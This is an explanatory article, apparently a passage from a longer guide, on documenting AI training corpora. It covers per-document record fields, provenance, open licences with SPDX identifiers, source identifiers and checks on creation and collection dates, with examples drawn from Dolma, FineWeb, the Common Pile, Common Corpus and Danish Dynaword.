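# Documenting AI training corpora: per-document metadata, provenance and open licences

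## What is a training corpus, and what does it mean to document one?

A training corpus is the collection of texts from which a language model learns. A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. Its developer trains it by running it over a very large body of existing writing and adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, to improve the predictions. The first stage, pretraining, uses general text of every kind. Later stages teach the model to follow instructions and hold conversations, using other data, much of it made for the purpose. Questions of origin and permission matter most for the pretraining corpus, because most of it was written by people who had no part in the project. Documenting a corpus means recording what it contains, where each part came from, what the builder did to it and on what terms others may use it.

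Developers measure corpora in tokens, the short pieces of text (a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark) that a model processes. *Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024) describes an English corpus of about three trillion tokens that the Allen Institute for AI released for anyone to study. Its 4.4 billion documents come from some 200 terabytes of raw text. Some corpora are now much larger. The model in *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) learned from 20.7 trillion tokens of web pages, code, PDF documents and synthetic text (text generated by other models).

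A document is one unit of text in a corpus, and what counts as a unit depends on the source. The figures for Dolma show how much the units differ in length, with the average number of tokens per document in the last column.

| Source in Dolma | Documents (millions) | Tokens (billions) | Tokens per document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages from Common Crawl | 3,370 | 2,281 | about 680 |
| Web pages from C4, an older Google corpus | 364 | 198 | about 540 |
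| Reddit posts | 377 | 89 | about 240 |
| Code files | 210 | 411 | about 2,000 |
| Scientific papers | 38.8 | 70 | about 1,800 |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks pages | 6.2 | 4.3 | about 690 |
| Project Gutenberg books | 0.056 | 6.0 | about 107,000 |

Web pages supply 80% of the tokens. The 56,000 books supply 0.2%, although the average book is as long as 160 average web pages.

### From the web to training text

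Most of the web text originally comes from Common Crawl, a nonprofit organisation that Gil Elbaz founded in 2007. About once a month, it copies a large sample of the public web with a crawler, a program that fetches pages automatically, and gives the copies away. The August 2026 crawl contains 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts, or 360 tebibytes of uncompressed content (Paris, Nagel and colleagues, 2026, *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available*). Common Crawl publishes each crawl as complete server responses (WARC files), extracted metadata (WAT files) and plain text (WET files). Compressed, the August plain text takes up about 6 tebibytes and the complete responses about 85. Common Crawl cites a 2024 Mozilla Foundation study in which at least 64% of 47 language models from 2019 to 2023 were trained on filtered versions of its data.

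The other common way to gather text is to download a whole collection of encyclopedia articles, scientific papers, code or old books from the organisation that holds it. That organisation's catalogue may supply a title, author and date for each item. Web pages seldom come with such orderly metadata, and they need far more work before they are fit for training.

*CuraWeb* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the counts for every step of that work. The team, at the Chinese company Meituan, began with twelve years of Common Crawl and extracted the main text of each page, discarding headers, footers and advertisements. Builders often do this themselves from the raw files. The pipeline in *MoganBert-TR* (2026), which produced a Turkish corpus, avoids Common Crawl's ready-made plain text because it still contains menus and boilerplate. The Meituan team next used a small classifier to keep only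 the English pages. They then computed a fingerprint of each text and dropped exact copies, which cut 184.9 billion raw documents to 41.4 billion. Removing pages from a blocklist of spam and adult sites left 39.1 billion.

Quality filters came next. Simple rules reject pages with, for instance, too few words or too small a share of letters. The usual thresholds tend to discard mathematics and code, and would have kept 12.7 billion documents. Li and colleagues loosened them and kept 34.2 billion. They then used a trained model to score writing, coherence, completeness and safety, which reduced the number to 23.2 billion. Removing near-copies, first by overlapping word sequences and then by similarity of meaning, left 6.4 billion, or about one raw document in 29. The team drew a weighted sample of two trillion tokens from these.

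Repetition on the web goes far beyond copied articles. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) reports that one drop-down menu, a list of month names, appeared 156,000 times in Common Crawl. The last step in most projects is mixing, in which the builder decides how much web text, code, science and other material the model will be trained on.

### Records and the JSONL format

The cleaned text usually ends up in JSONL files. JSON is a plain-text notation for structured data, in which curly braces enclose named fields and their values. A JSONL file holds one JSON object on each line. In a corpus each object is a record: the text of one document together with the metadata stored beside it. Two invented records might look like this:

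```
{"id": "news-17", "text": "The island ferry stopped on Monday.", "source": "doi:10.5555/ferry17", "licence": "CC BY 4.0"}
{"id": "book-02", "text": "CHAPTER I\nIt was a wet spring.", "source": "doi:10.5555/spring02", "licence": "public domain"}
```

The text of the second record contains a line break after "CHAPTER I", which the file represents by the two characters `\n`. The entry *newline-delimited JSON (NDJSON)* in Real Python's online reference for programmers attributes the format's usefulness to this detail. JSON forbids raw line breaks inside a string, so a real line break in the file can only mark the end of a record. The JSON Lines specification also requires UTF-8 encoding and a valid JSON value on every line.

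A program can therefore read one line, test the document, write it out or drop it, and move on to the next, holding only one record in memory at a time however large the file is. If the records were in one long JSON list, an ordinary parser would have to read the whole file, perhaps terabytes, before it returned anything. A builder can also split a JSONL file at any line break and rejoin the pieces without harm. NVIDIA's *Working with DocumentDataset*, a manual for the company's data-processing software, recommends splitting the data into pieces called shards, with names like books_00.jsonl and books_01.jsonl. Several machines can then divide the shards between them. If a long job is interrupted, NVIDIA's software compares the input and output folders and resumes with the missing shards. The main alternative to JSONL is Parquet, a binary format that programs read faster but people cannot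 read directly.

### Metadata, provenance and rights

Metadata is information about a document that is not part of its text. Some of it exists before the corpus builder starts work. Each entry in a Common Crawl file opens with a header that gives the address of the page and the time of the crawl. In an example from Common Crawl's documentation, the header records that the crawler fetched a page of the Advocate Health website on 4 December 2013 at 15:30:35 UTC. Other items, such as the author or publication date, appear in the page itself and must be extracted, which many builders do not do. According to the pipeline comparison in *CORTEX* (2026), four well-known web corpora (FineWeb-Edu, DCLM, C4 and Nemotron-CC) have no step for extracting metadata from the page. Their builders could still copy the address and crawl date from the header, but a publication date that is not extracted at this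 stage is hard to recover later from the text alone.

Provenance is where a document came from, who made it, and what was done to it on the way into the corpus. For a crawled news article, it covers the newspaper, the reporter, the web address, the particular crawl, and the filters and edits applied to the copy. Other metadata, such as a word count, is not part of provenance.

Copyright is the legal right to control the copying, adaptation and distribution of an original work, and the author gets it automatically. A licence is the rights holder's permission for others to do some of these things, usually on conditions. A work is in the public domain when no copyright restricts it, because the term has run out, the law never protected it or the owner gave up the rights. An open licence lets anyone use, change and share the work for any purpose.

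### Three levels of description

Developers can describe training data at the level of the model, the dataset or the individual document. Suppose a freelance journalist published an article in a local newspaper in 2019 and now asks a developer whether the article is in its training data, and on what terms.

A model-level description is a public summary of everything the developer used. California and the European Union now require one, and *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) traces the idea partly to academic campaigns for "nutrition facts" about AI. In *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, Orr (2026) examined the summary that OpenAI published under the Californian law. It lists publicly available internet sources, datasets licensed from third parties, synthetic data, and data from users and human labellers. Orr objects that a copyright holder cannot learn from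 it whether a given work is included. Google's description for its Gemini 3 Pro model is similarly broad. The extract in Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* includes "other datasets that Google acquires or generates in the course of its business operations". From this, the journalist learns that the article may well be included. A more detailed summary would help a little. According to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, a creator may get a source's name and the period of collection, but the Californian law does not expressly require a searchable list of works. Some developers have not published even a summary. A preliminary count in AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* found 46 models without the one that EU law requires.

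At the dataset level, a dataset card or datasheet describes a whole corpus: its sources, size, languages, processing and intended uses. Croissant, a standard vocabulary, makes such descriptions machine-readable. In the table of Dolma's sources above, for example, the journalist can see that the corpus holds 3.37 billion Common Crawl pages. A search of Common Crawl's public index may turn up the article's address, which would prove that the crawler copied the page but not that the copy survived filtering. Li and colleagues discarded all but a few per cent of their raw documents, and different thresholds would have discarded different ones. If a news aggregator had reprinted the article, deduplication would have kept one copy, possibly the aggregator's, in which case the newspaper's address would not appear in the corpus. The dataset card also cannot establish the article's licence terms, because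 a licence on the compilation does not change the rights in the article.

The journalist, or someone with access to the corpus, can answer both halves of the question by searching the per-document records for the article's address or a distinctive sentence. A match shows that the article is in the corpus, where the builder got it, and which licence the builder believed applied. If the corpus held only bare text, a search could find the article's sentences but not their source or licence.

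Baack, Biderman and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training*, point out that a "work" in copyright law does not always correspond to one document in a corpus. A web page may combine an article under full copyright with a photograph under a Creative Commons licence. A program can easily detect the licence link, but Baack and colleagues know of no automatic way to tell whether it covers the article or the photograph. Even in a complete record, the licence field is therefore the builder's claim about the article, and it can be wrong.

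A record also describes the corpus and not the model. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, note that outsiders cannot normally verify that a developer trained a model on the published data and nothing else. Different processors round numbers differently, so repeating the training exactly gives slightly different weights, and small undisclosed additions to the data could go unnoticed among those differences. They trained a small model with arithmetic that gives identical results on every supported machine, so anyone can replay a single training step and compare the outcome bit for bit. For every other model, the journalist who finds the article in a published corpus still has to trust the developer that the model was trained on that corpus.

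### How disclosure has changed

Developers of leading models used to say more about their data. In 2019, Google built C4 from a single Common Crawl snapshot to train its T5 models, and published the code and other information outsiders needed to construct the corpus. In 2023, Meta described the data sources for its first LLaMA model in enough detail for another group to try to reproduce the data as the RedPajama corpus. Later that year, Meta released the weights of LLaMA 2 but, as Soldaini and colleagues complained, described the composition of its training data only vaguely.

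That has become normal. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google release neither the weights nor the corpora of their leading models. Open-weight models such as Qwen, Kimi and DeepSeek can be downloaded for free, but their developers only partly disclose the training data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored thirteen companies on a hundred indicators of openness. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and training data was among the subjects on which companies disclosed least. The two averages are not strictly comparable, because the 2025 index had 55 new indicators, stricter wording for some old ones, and several companies it had not scored before. But Meta, Mistral and OpenAI, which appear in both editions, lost 29, 37 and 14 points, and some companies stopped disclosing things they had disclosed earlier.

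Baack and colleagues say that public-interest projects and companies commonly cite the threat of litigation as a reason for not disclosing the details of their training data, though it is one of several factors. A precise list of the texts in a corpus also identifies people who might sue. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to settle a single copyright case, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, for $1.5 billion. Companies also cite trade secrecy, as xAI does in its challenge to the Californian law. If a corpus contained only text that its builder may lawfully share, litigation would be less of a reason to withhold these details, but concerns about trade secrecy would remain.

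A smaller group of developers still publishes the corpus along with the model. Donaghy and colleagues list OLMo, Apertus, Marin and Pythia, and their own model also belongs in this group. A published corpus can still be incompletely documented. Pythia was trained on The Pile, which the nonprofit research group EleutherAI released in 2020. In the talk *Building Public Data for LLMs*, Biderman, EleutherAI's executive director, concedes that The Pile came with detailed information about the corpus as a whole but no licence information for individual documents. Biderman adds that most machine-learning projects still do not record licences for each document.

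## What should each document's record contain?

A model can learn from records that contain only text. The other fields help people who later need to find a document, such as a builder who has promised to delete it or a journalist who wants to know whether an article is in the corpus. Several projects take their field names from the record format that the Allen Institute for AI (AI2) defined for Dolma. They include the Common Pile (EleutherAI's corpus of public domain and openly licensed text) and Danish Dynaword (a Danish collection that its maintainers keep extending).

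### The Dolma format

According to AI2's *Data Format*, a page in the Dolma software manual, every record must have the fields `id`, `text` and `source`. The fields `added`, `created` and `metadata` are optional.

The `text` field holds the content of the document, and in ordinary pretraining nothing else in the record reaches the model.

The `id` is an identifier specific to the source, such as a paper's arXiv number. AI2 wants it so that a builder can trace a document in any version of the corpus back to the original. It also lets the builder keep a blocklist of documents to leave out, perhaps because of a takedown request or because the text also appears in a test for models. Both uses require the identifier to stay the same across versions, which becomes difficult once a builder merges or splits documents.

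An `id` has to be unique only within its source, because `source` (for example, "common-crawl") and `id` together identify a record. Dolma may hold a document 123 from C4 and another document 123 from GitHub. The arXiv material in the Common Pile also needs both fields. arXiv releases the abstract of every paper under CC0, a legal tool with which owners give up their copyright, whatever licence the author chose for the full text. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) describes taking all the abstracts but only the openly licensed papers, so the same arXiv number can belong to two documents with different licences.

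Builders sometimes use `source` for something other than a text's origin. olmOCR, AI2's own program for turning PDF files into text, writes its output in the Dolma format. The example in olmOCR's *Viewing results* gives the program's name, "olmocr", as the `source`. It records the origin only as a path to a file on a storage server, which doesn't help anyone without access to that server.

The `added` field gives the date AI2 obtained the copy, and `created` gives the date of the original. AI2 accepts a best guess for `created` if the true date is unavailable, but the format has no way to mark which dates are guesses.

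The `metadata` field can contain anything specific to the source, such as the licence of a code file. AI2 asks builders above all to preserve identifiers. If a catalogue has its own number for a paper, the record should also keep the paper's arXiv ID, PubMed ID and DOI (digital object identifier, a permanent number that publishers register for an article). The other contents are up to the builder, so a record can follow the format without including a licence, author or address.

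People who load Dolma itself get records of that kind. TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, offers a copy whose 3.4 billion documents each have five fields, none of them `metadata`. The loading script for a later version, 1.7, still has a line for `metadata`, but it is disabled.

AI2 also separates what a builder knows about a document from what a program has estimated. Estimates go into parallel "attributes" files, which repeat each document's `source` and `id` in the same order. For example, a language detector might score the first 300 characters of a text 0.9 for English and the next 240 characters 0.3. When AI2 improves a classifier, it can rewrite these small files without changing the documents. The separation also keeps readers from mistaking an estimate for a fact from the source.

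### Rights holder, licence and evidence

Biderman describes a different minimum for the Common Pile, in which every document needs the name of its author or rights holder, its actual licence and a link to the original. Ideally, each document also has a creation date, an access date and a unique identifier. Unlike Dolma's mandatory fields, which help people process a corpus, Biderman's minimum helps anyone who wants to check it or pass it on.

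Licences such as CC BY (Creative Commons Attribution) require anyone who redistributes a text to credit its author, so the record needs the author's name. It also needs a separate field for the rights holder, who may be someone else. For example, a researcher who has signed the copyright over to a journal can no longer offer the article under an open licence. If the researcher does so anyway, a reader can spot the problem only if the record names both parties.

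Biderman asks for the "actual" licence because builders commonly make one statement for a whole sub-corpus, such as that its GitHub data includes MIT, BSD and Apache 2.0 code. Biderman considers this better than nothing but insufficient. A user who wants only the MIT files cannot find them. The Common Pile team met this problem in Stack v2, a large code collection that was released with some files that had no licence. They went back to the output of ScanCode, a licence detector, and worked out a licence for each file.

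Baack and colleagues advise builders to record each item's permissions, along with the metadata needed to determine them and the method used. Their examples of such metadata are the web address, the crawl date, the HTTP headers and the HTML metadata. HTTP headers are lines that a server sends ahead of a page, with details such as the file type and sometimes instructions to crawlers. HTML metadata consists of tags inside the page that a browser does not display, which may give the author, the publication date or the licence.

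Builders who start from Common Crawl's WET files lose most of this evidence. Hugging Face, a company whose site hosts many public datasets, notes that the HTML and request metadata are in the WARC files. Neither set contains a site's robots.txt, the file in which its owner states which pages crawlers may fetch. Common Crawl stored the robots.txt files from its October 2025 crawl separately, and they take up 0.15 tebibytes, against 97.73 for the WARC files. Copying all of this into every record would be wasteful. A pointer to the archived response is enough for as long as the archive exists.

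The method used to identify a licence matters because identical licence values can rest on different evidence. One paper may be recorded as CC BY because its author chose that licence when uploading it to arXiv, and another because OpenAlex, a catalogue of scholarly works, listed it that way. Kandpal and colleagues excluded OpenAlex because its licence data was inaccurate. If each record states the method, a builder who stops trusting a catalogue can remove only the documents that depended on it. Otherwise, the builder has to doubt every CC BY document in the corpus.

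### What five corpora store

FineWeb is Hugging Face's English corpus of Common Crawl pages. Common Corpus, from the French company Pleias, has about two trillion tokens in many languages. Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues (2025) define each of its fields in *Common Corpus*. The table compares these two with Dolma, the Common Pile and version 1.1.0 of Danish Dynaword, which has 891,080 documents from 34 sources. The Dolma column lists the fields a user gets on loading the corpus. The Common Pile's fields vary by source, and its column lists those of its arXiv papers.

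| Information | Dolma | FineWeb | Common Pile (arXiv papers) | Common Corpus | Danish Dynaword |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | `text` | `text` | `text` | `text` | `text` |
| Identifier | `id` | `id`, Common Crawl's own record ID | `id`, the arXiv number | `identifier` | `id` |
| Source or sub-corpus | `source` | `dump`, the name of the crawl | `source` | `collection`, `open_type` | `source` |
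| Address of the original | no field | `url`, `file_path` | `url` in `metadata` | often the `identifier` | no field |
| Creation date | `created` | no field | `created` | `date` | `created`, a range |
| Collection date | `added` | `date` | `added` | no field | `added` |
| Author or rights holder | no field | no field | `authors`, `submitter` in `metadata` | `creator`, an institution | no field |
| Licence | no field | no field | `license` in `metadata` | `license` | no field; one datasheet per source |
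| How the builder determined the licence | no field | no field | no field | no field | no field |
| Other | none | `language`, `language_score`, `token_count` | none | `title`, `language`, `word_count`, `token_count` | `token_count` |

Only the Common Pile's records satisfy Biderman's minimum, and none of the five has a field for the method that Baack and colleagues ask for. FineWeb has no licence field, but it comes closest to preserving the evidence because its `file_path` and `id` lead to the complete server response in Common Crawl's archive, where a reader can look for a licence tag.

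Two corpora can use the same field name for different things. In FineWeb, `date` is the day the page was crawled, while in Common Corpus it is the date the work was created. A program that merged the two corpora by field name would mix crawl dates with creation dates, and nothing in the merged records would show which was which.

Langlais and colleagues define the `creator` field in Common Corpus as the institution that published, collected or curated the resource, so it may name the library that scanned a book rather than the book's author. That is useful provenance for a text whose copyright has expired. But about 365 billion tokens of Common Corpus are under CC BY or CC BY-SA, its share-alike variant, and both licences require credit to the author. Where the field holds only an institution, a redistributor has to follow the link to the original to find out whom to credit.

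A field can also exist but be empty or nearly useless. The `date` column is empty in the rows from a 2013 crawl shown on Hugging Face's *fineweb edu* page. A Danish Dynaword record for a volume by the writer Jeppe Aakjær has a `created` range of 1700 to 2022, which covers the whole archive the volume came from, although the title page at the start of the text is dated 1919.

More fields take more space, and the increase is noticeable for short documents. The *FineWeb Datasheet* includes a complete record for a recipe page whose text is 295 characters long. The values that trace its origin (record ID, crawl, address, date and file path) take up about 340 characters. The same values would add about a tenth to a Common Crawl page of average length in Dolma, which is roughly 3,000 characters.

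### Source URIs: addresses and lasting identifiers

A source URI is the address or permanent identifier that lets someone find the original document. A web address is the obvious choice but has weaknesses. The one in the recipe record, for example, ends in tracking codes because the crawler followed a link from a panel of similar recipes, so someone searching the corpus for the page's plain address would get no exact match.

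One address can also correspond to many documents, because crawlers return to the same pages year after year. In an experiment, Hugging Face kept only one FineWeb document per address, which removed 71.5% of the tokens and left 5.6 trillion out of 20 trillion. An address alone therefore cannot show which copy of a page the model learned from.

Web addresses can also stop working. The image dataset LAION contains captions and the addresses of images, not the images themselves, so it loses an item whenever a link breaks. Baack and colleagues mention broken links among the defects that the makers of PD12M, a newer image dataset, set out to fix. In other cases the address still works but the text has changed. Wikipedia deals with this by numbering every revision. A record for its article on the 10th Tank Corps that includes the revision number 1167219203 refers to the text as it stood in July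 2023, even if editors have changed it since.

Lasting identifiers differ in what they identify. A DOI identifies a published work. When a journal moves to a new site, the publisher updates the registry so that the DOI leads to the new address. The publisher may also correct the file without changing the DOI, so the DOI does not identify an exact file. An arXiv ID with its version number identifies one version of a paper.

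Software Heritage, an archive of public source code, computes its identifiers from the content. Anyone with a copy of a file can recompute its identifier, and changing a single character produces a different one. The identifier stays valid after the original repository disappears from GitHub.

A crawl record ID, such as the `id` in FineWeb, identifies one visit to one page, so the next visit gets a new ID even if the page has not changed. This ID is the most exact pointer for web text, but it is useful only while Common Crawl keeps the file.

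Official numbers don't always make good identifiers. Baack and colleagues point out that the US Copyright Office's numbers for works are not necessarily unique, because the office changed its numbering system several times over the past century.

A good identifier can replace many other fields. The French portion of Common Corpus includes nearly three million newspaper and periodical editions from Gallica, the digital library of the French National Library. Pleias's release of these editions has only a few fields, but one is the Gallica ID, which anyone can use to look up more in the library's catalogue. Similarly, a DOI leads to a paper's title, authors and publication date.

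The web address is still worth keeping beside the lasting identifier. Robots.txt files and most terms of use apply to whole sites, so a builder who later learns that a site objected needs the addresses to find its pages. People also know where they published something, so the journalist can search for the newspaper's address without knowing Common Crawl's ID for the article. The records in *Ultra FineWeb L1*, a derived web corpus, hold the address and the crawl record ID, along with the crawl date and the name of the source file.

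### SPDX identifiers for the licence field

SPDX, a Linux Foundation standard for describing software packages, includes a list of licences, each with one fixed short name, such as `MIT`, `Apache-2.0`, `CC-BY-4.0` or `CC-BY-SA-3.0`. Baack and colleagues recommend these names for corpora so that different tools can read each other's records.

Common Corpus does not use standard licence identifiers consistently. The ten most common values in its licence field include "CC-By", with 288 billion tokens, and "CC-BY-4.0", with 2 billion. A program that selects records with the exact value "CC-BY-4.0" would find less than 1% of the CC BY text. The version matters because under version 4.0, a user who breaches the conditions automatically regains permission by correcting the breach within 30 days of discovering it, and version 3.0 has no such rule. If the builder did not record the version, the only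 remedy is to return to the source. For Creative Commons licences, the Common Pile's arXiv records use long strings that contain the licence's name and full web address. The address includes the version, so a short script could convert every string to an SPDX identifier.

Another licence value in Common Corpus is "Open license", which covers 10 billion tokens. From it, a user can infer that somebody thought redistribution was allowed, but not on which conditions. The ten largest values together account for 1.75 trillion of the corpus's 2 trillion tokens. The tenth covers 1.9 billion, so the remaining 248 billion tokens would need at least 132 more values. If there are fewer, part of the corpus has no licence value.

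Langlais and colleagues write that the metadata includes licence information for the vast majority of Common Corpus, but Kandpal and colleagues object that the corpus does not retain full licensing information for each document across all sources. Both statements can be true, since a corpus may have a licence field for nearly every document and still leave the exact terms of many unclear.

SPDX helps less with the public domain, which covers 57% of the tokens in Common Corpus. EleutherAI's blog post *The Common Pile v0.1* points out that the public domain is a legal status, not a licence, and differs between jurisdictions. CC0 has an SPDX identifier because an owner has to apply it, but a novel from 1880 has no such document. SPDX lets users define their own identifiers with the prefix `LicenseRef-`, so a builder could write `LicenseRef-PublicDomain-US`. The record should then also give the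 reason, such as the year of publication or the fact that a US federal employee wrote the text. For some works, the Biodiversity Heritage Library states only that the institution that scanned them determined there were no known copyright restrictions. The Common Pile team left these works out until they could find out how thoroughly the institutions had checked.

SPDX can also combine licences. Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, releases its users' posts under CC BY-SA, but the licence version has changed. Each Stack Exchange document in the Common Pile contains a question and all its answers. If the question was posted before a version change and an answer after it, the correct value is an expression such as `CC-BY-SA-3.0 AND CC-BY-SA-4.0`, because a single licence name would be wrong for part of the text.

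### Where the licence belongs

Builders disagree about whether to repeat the licence in every record or state it once for each source, and Common Corpus and Danish Dynaword have moved in opposite directions. In the first release of Common Corpus, in November 2024, each record had an identifier, the text, a character count, a file name and two numbers for the part of the corpus. According to the *Common Corpus* dataset card, the second release added the licence, date, title and creator. Early records in Danish Dynaword included a licence, but those in version 1.1.0 do not. The licence is instead in a datasheet for each of the corpus's 34 sources.

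Recording licences in datasheets suits a corpus in which nearly every source has a single licence. Maintainers have room there to explain complicated cases, such as Danish Dynaword's legal texts from retsinformation.dk, the state's legal information system. These texts come under "Danish Copyright Law", and no short identifier can convey what that means for a reuser. Datasheets also make corrections easier. Version 1.1.0 of Danish Dynaword gives the licence of the Danish Wikipedia as CC0, although Wikipedia's text is under CC BY-SA. The maintainers can correct this by editing one datasheet, whereas they would have to rewrite the data files if every record included the licence.

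But a datasheet cannot describe a source with mixed licences. Only about 15% of arXiv papers have a licence that the Common Pile accepts, so a single licence statement for all of arXiv would be wrong for most papers or too vague to use. GitHub code and PubMed Central's medical articles also have mixed licences. The Common Pile puts a licence in the `metadata` of each of its four million PubMed records.

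Records also get separated from their datasheets when a developer mixes shards from many corpora to train a model. If each record states its own licence, the developer can still filter the mixture. This is useful because users disagree about which licences are acceptable. KL3M, a corpus made up almost entirely of government documents, excludes CC BY-SA text, while the Common Pile includes it. Biderman argues that a corpus does not need a single licence and that granularity is more important.

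Each record can include the licence without taking up much more space. Adding a field with the value `CC-BY-4.0` to all of Danish Dynaword's records would take about 21 megabytes, compared with 13 gigabytes of text.

Common Pile's *github_archive*, a collection of GitHub discussions, stores licences in a separate 1.85-gigabyte file, `licenses.jsonl`, beside the data. Comments inherit the licence of their code repository, so a lookup file makes sense when thousands of comments share one licence, but anyone who copies the data files without it loses the licence information.

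The builder could combine most of the advantages by generating each record's licence value from the datasheet whenever it produces a new version. The maintainers would correct a mistake in one place, and the next version would have the right value in every record. For sources with mixed licences, the value would have to come from each document. Neither method corrects copies that others have already downloaded.

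The licence should also be a separate field, not an entry inside `metadata`. Dolma's loading script dropped the entire `metadata` object, including any code licences and paper identifiers AI2 had put there.

### A complete record

Here is a record for an imaginary paper that a builder downloaded from a journal's website. It would be a single line in a JSONL file. The address lacks its usual prefix.

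```
{
  "id": "coast-000417",
  "text": "Tidal mixing in a shallow estuary\n\nWe measured salinity at nine points...",
  "source": "coastal-journals",
  "created": "2021-07-05",
  "added": "2026-03-02T09:14:00Z",
  "license": "CC-BY-4.0",
  "license_method": "licence tag in the article page, confirmed by hand in the PDF",
  "doi": "10.5555/estuary.2021.07",
  "url": "journal.example/articles/estuary-07.pdf",
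  "metadata": {
    "title": "Tidal mixing in a shallow estuary",
    "authors": "Ines Falk; Omar Reed",
    "rights_holder": "Ines Falk; Omar Reed",
    "version": "published article, first version",
    "snapshot": "raw/2026-03/coast.warc.gz, entry 417",
    "extractor": "pdf-to-text 2.1"
  }
}
```

The first five fields and `metadata` come from the Dolma format. The licence, its method, the DOI and the address are at the top level, where a loading script is less likely to discard them. `snapshot` points to the builder's own archive, which holds the server's complete reply for the article page and the PDF, and the site's robots.txt from the same day. The archive includes the HTTP headers and HTML metadata that Baack and colleagues want, so the record doesn't need to repeat them.

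| Field | Why it is there | What becomes impossible without it |
|---|---|---|
| `id` | Identifies the record in every version of the corpus | Putting the paper on a blocklist, or attaching a new quality score to it |
| `text` | Supplies the training text | Training on the paper |
| `source` | Completes the `id` and leads to the datasheet | Telling apart two documents that have the same number |
| `created` | Dates the writing | Selecting texts from before a given year |
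| `added` | Fixes the day to which the licence claim applies | Judging whether a later change of licence affects this copy |
| `license` | States the terms in a form that programs can read | Filtering by licence; a cautious user must leave the paper out |
| `license_method` | States how the builder reached the licence value | Finding the other documents that rest on the same faulty evidence |
| `doi` | Leads to the paper wherever the publisher puts it | Finding the original after the address dies |
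| `url` | Records where the copy came from | Removing everything from a site whose owner objects |
| `title` | Lets a person recognise the paper | Searching for it by name |
| `authors` | Supplies the names to credit | Meeting the attribution condition of CC BY |
| `rights_holder` | Names the party entitled to grant the licence | Noticing that the authors had signed their rights away |
| `version` | Separates the published text from drafts and corrections | Knowing which text the licence and date refer to |
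| `snapshot` | Preserves the evidence | Proving what the page displayed on the day of collection |
| `extractor` | Names the program that turned the PDF into text | Finding every paper that a faulty version garbled |

If the builder doesn't record a document's title or authors, the DOI registry can usually supply them years later. There is no similar backup for the collection date, method or snapshot, so a builder with little time should record these first.

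Kandpal and colleagues warn that owners may change the licence on their work after a builder has collected it. For example, the journal's site might state in 2028 that all rights are reserved. Creative Commons licences are irrevocable, so people who received a copy under CC BY may go on using it under those terms. The builder can rely on this only with proof that the paper carried the licence in March 2026.

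The `version` field helps show which version of a document the date and licence belong to. For example, the Common Pile's record for a paper on hashing by Daniel Lemire and Owen Kaser has a `created` date of 31 May 2007 and a CC BY 4.0 licence, but Creative Commons did not publish that licence until 2013. The date probably belongs to the first version on arXiv and the licence to a later one, but the record has no version number to confirm this.

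## What do the publication, collection and build dates tell, and can they be trusted?

A date in a record can refer to several events, and builders often mix them up. Suppose a local newspaper published an article about an island ferry, and the article later reached a corpus through Common Crawl. The article then has four dates, shown in the table with invented values.

| Date | Event | Ferry article |
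|---|---|---|
| Creation date | The newspaper published the article | 12 March 2019 |
| Capture date | Common Crawl's crawler copied the page | 21 April 2019 |
| Collection date | The corpus builder downloaded that crawl | 3 November 2025 |
| Build date | The builder produced version 1.0 of the corpus | 20 January 2026 |

For builders who run their own crawler, the capture and collection dates are the same. The build date applies to a whole version of the corpus, so the builder can state it once in the datasheet. If version 1.1 follows in June 2026, the article's other three dates do not change. Build dates show which versions should reflect a removal request. For example, if the newspaper asks in March 2026 for the article to be removed, version 1.0 was built too early to reflect the request, but the builder should have left the article out of version 1.1.

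### An automatic check

The dates must come in this order, although neighbouring dates may be equal:

```
creation date ≤ capture date ≤ collection date ≤ build date
```

A page must exist before a crawler can copy it, and a builder must obtain the copy before releasing it. A short script can therefore flag any record whose dates are out of this order. For example, if the ferry article's creation date were 1 June 2019, the script would flag it because Common Crawl copied the page in April. The extraction program might have picked the day the ferry was due to resume.

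Dates differ in precision, so the script has to treat each one as a range of days. "1919" could mean any day of that year, so the script should flag it only if 1 January 1919 falls after the capture date. It should also allow a day's difference for time zones, because a newspaper in Auckland can date a page 13 March while it is still 12 March in UTC, which crawl records use.

The script finds only impossible dates. If the extraction program had chosen 1987, the year the ferry line opened, the dates would still be in order and nobody would notice the error. Builders can catch some of these errors by checking a whole source for suspicious patterns, such as every document having the same creation and collection date, or thousands dating from 1 January 1970, the value that many programs store when the real date is missing.

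### What existing date fields contain

The documentation of olmOCR, the PDF converter, includes an example record with 3 March 2026 as both `created` and `added`. A second example has 1 January 2024 in both fields, while in a third `created` is seven weeks earlier than `added`. Converting a PDF does not reveal when the text was written, so the identical dates are probably the day of conversion. A 1998 report converted in 2026 and dated this way would enter a corpus as a text from 2026. It would also pass the ordering check, which allows equal dates. Leaving `created` empty would be better than entering a false date.

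The Aakjær record in Danish Dynaword gives a date range of 1700 to 2022, but its `added` date is 14 September 2020, so the last part of the range is impossible. A range that describes a whole archive belongs in the datasheet.

Organisations can define the same field differently. AI2 uses Dolma's `added` field for the time it acquired the data, but Oumi, whose software loads Dolma and other corpora for training, describes it as the time the entry joined the dataset. For the ferry article, AI2's definition would give 3 November 2025, and Oumi's could equally give 20 January 2026.

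FineWeb's recipe record confirms that `date` is the capture date. Its value is 15 October 2021 at 21:20 UTC, which falls within the period given in the name of the page's Common Crawl file, 19:24 to 22:24 that day. The record has no field for the date Hugging Face downloaded the crawl. Where `date` is empty, the file name can often replace it. For example, the undated 2013 rows that Hugging Face displays come from a file whose name contains the time 09:26 on 16 May 2013.

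The crawl's name is a cruder substitute. Skeptric's *Common Crawl Time Ranges*, a blog post that compares crawl names with capture dates, gives 23 April to 1 May for the crawl named after the 17th week of 2017, which is one day beyond that week at each end. Crawl names from before mid-2014 match the dates less well.

### Finding the creation date

An extraction program usually looks for a web page's creation date first in the tags that many publishers add for search engines and social networks, such as `datePublished` or `article:published_time`. If it finds no date there, it tries the URL, which on many news sites contains something like /2019/03/12/, and then the visible text near the headline.

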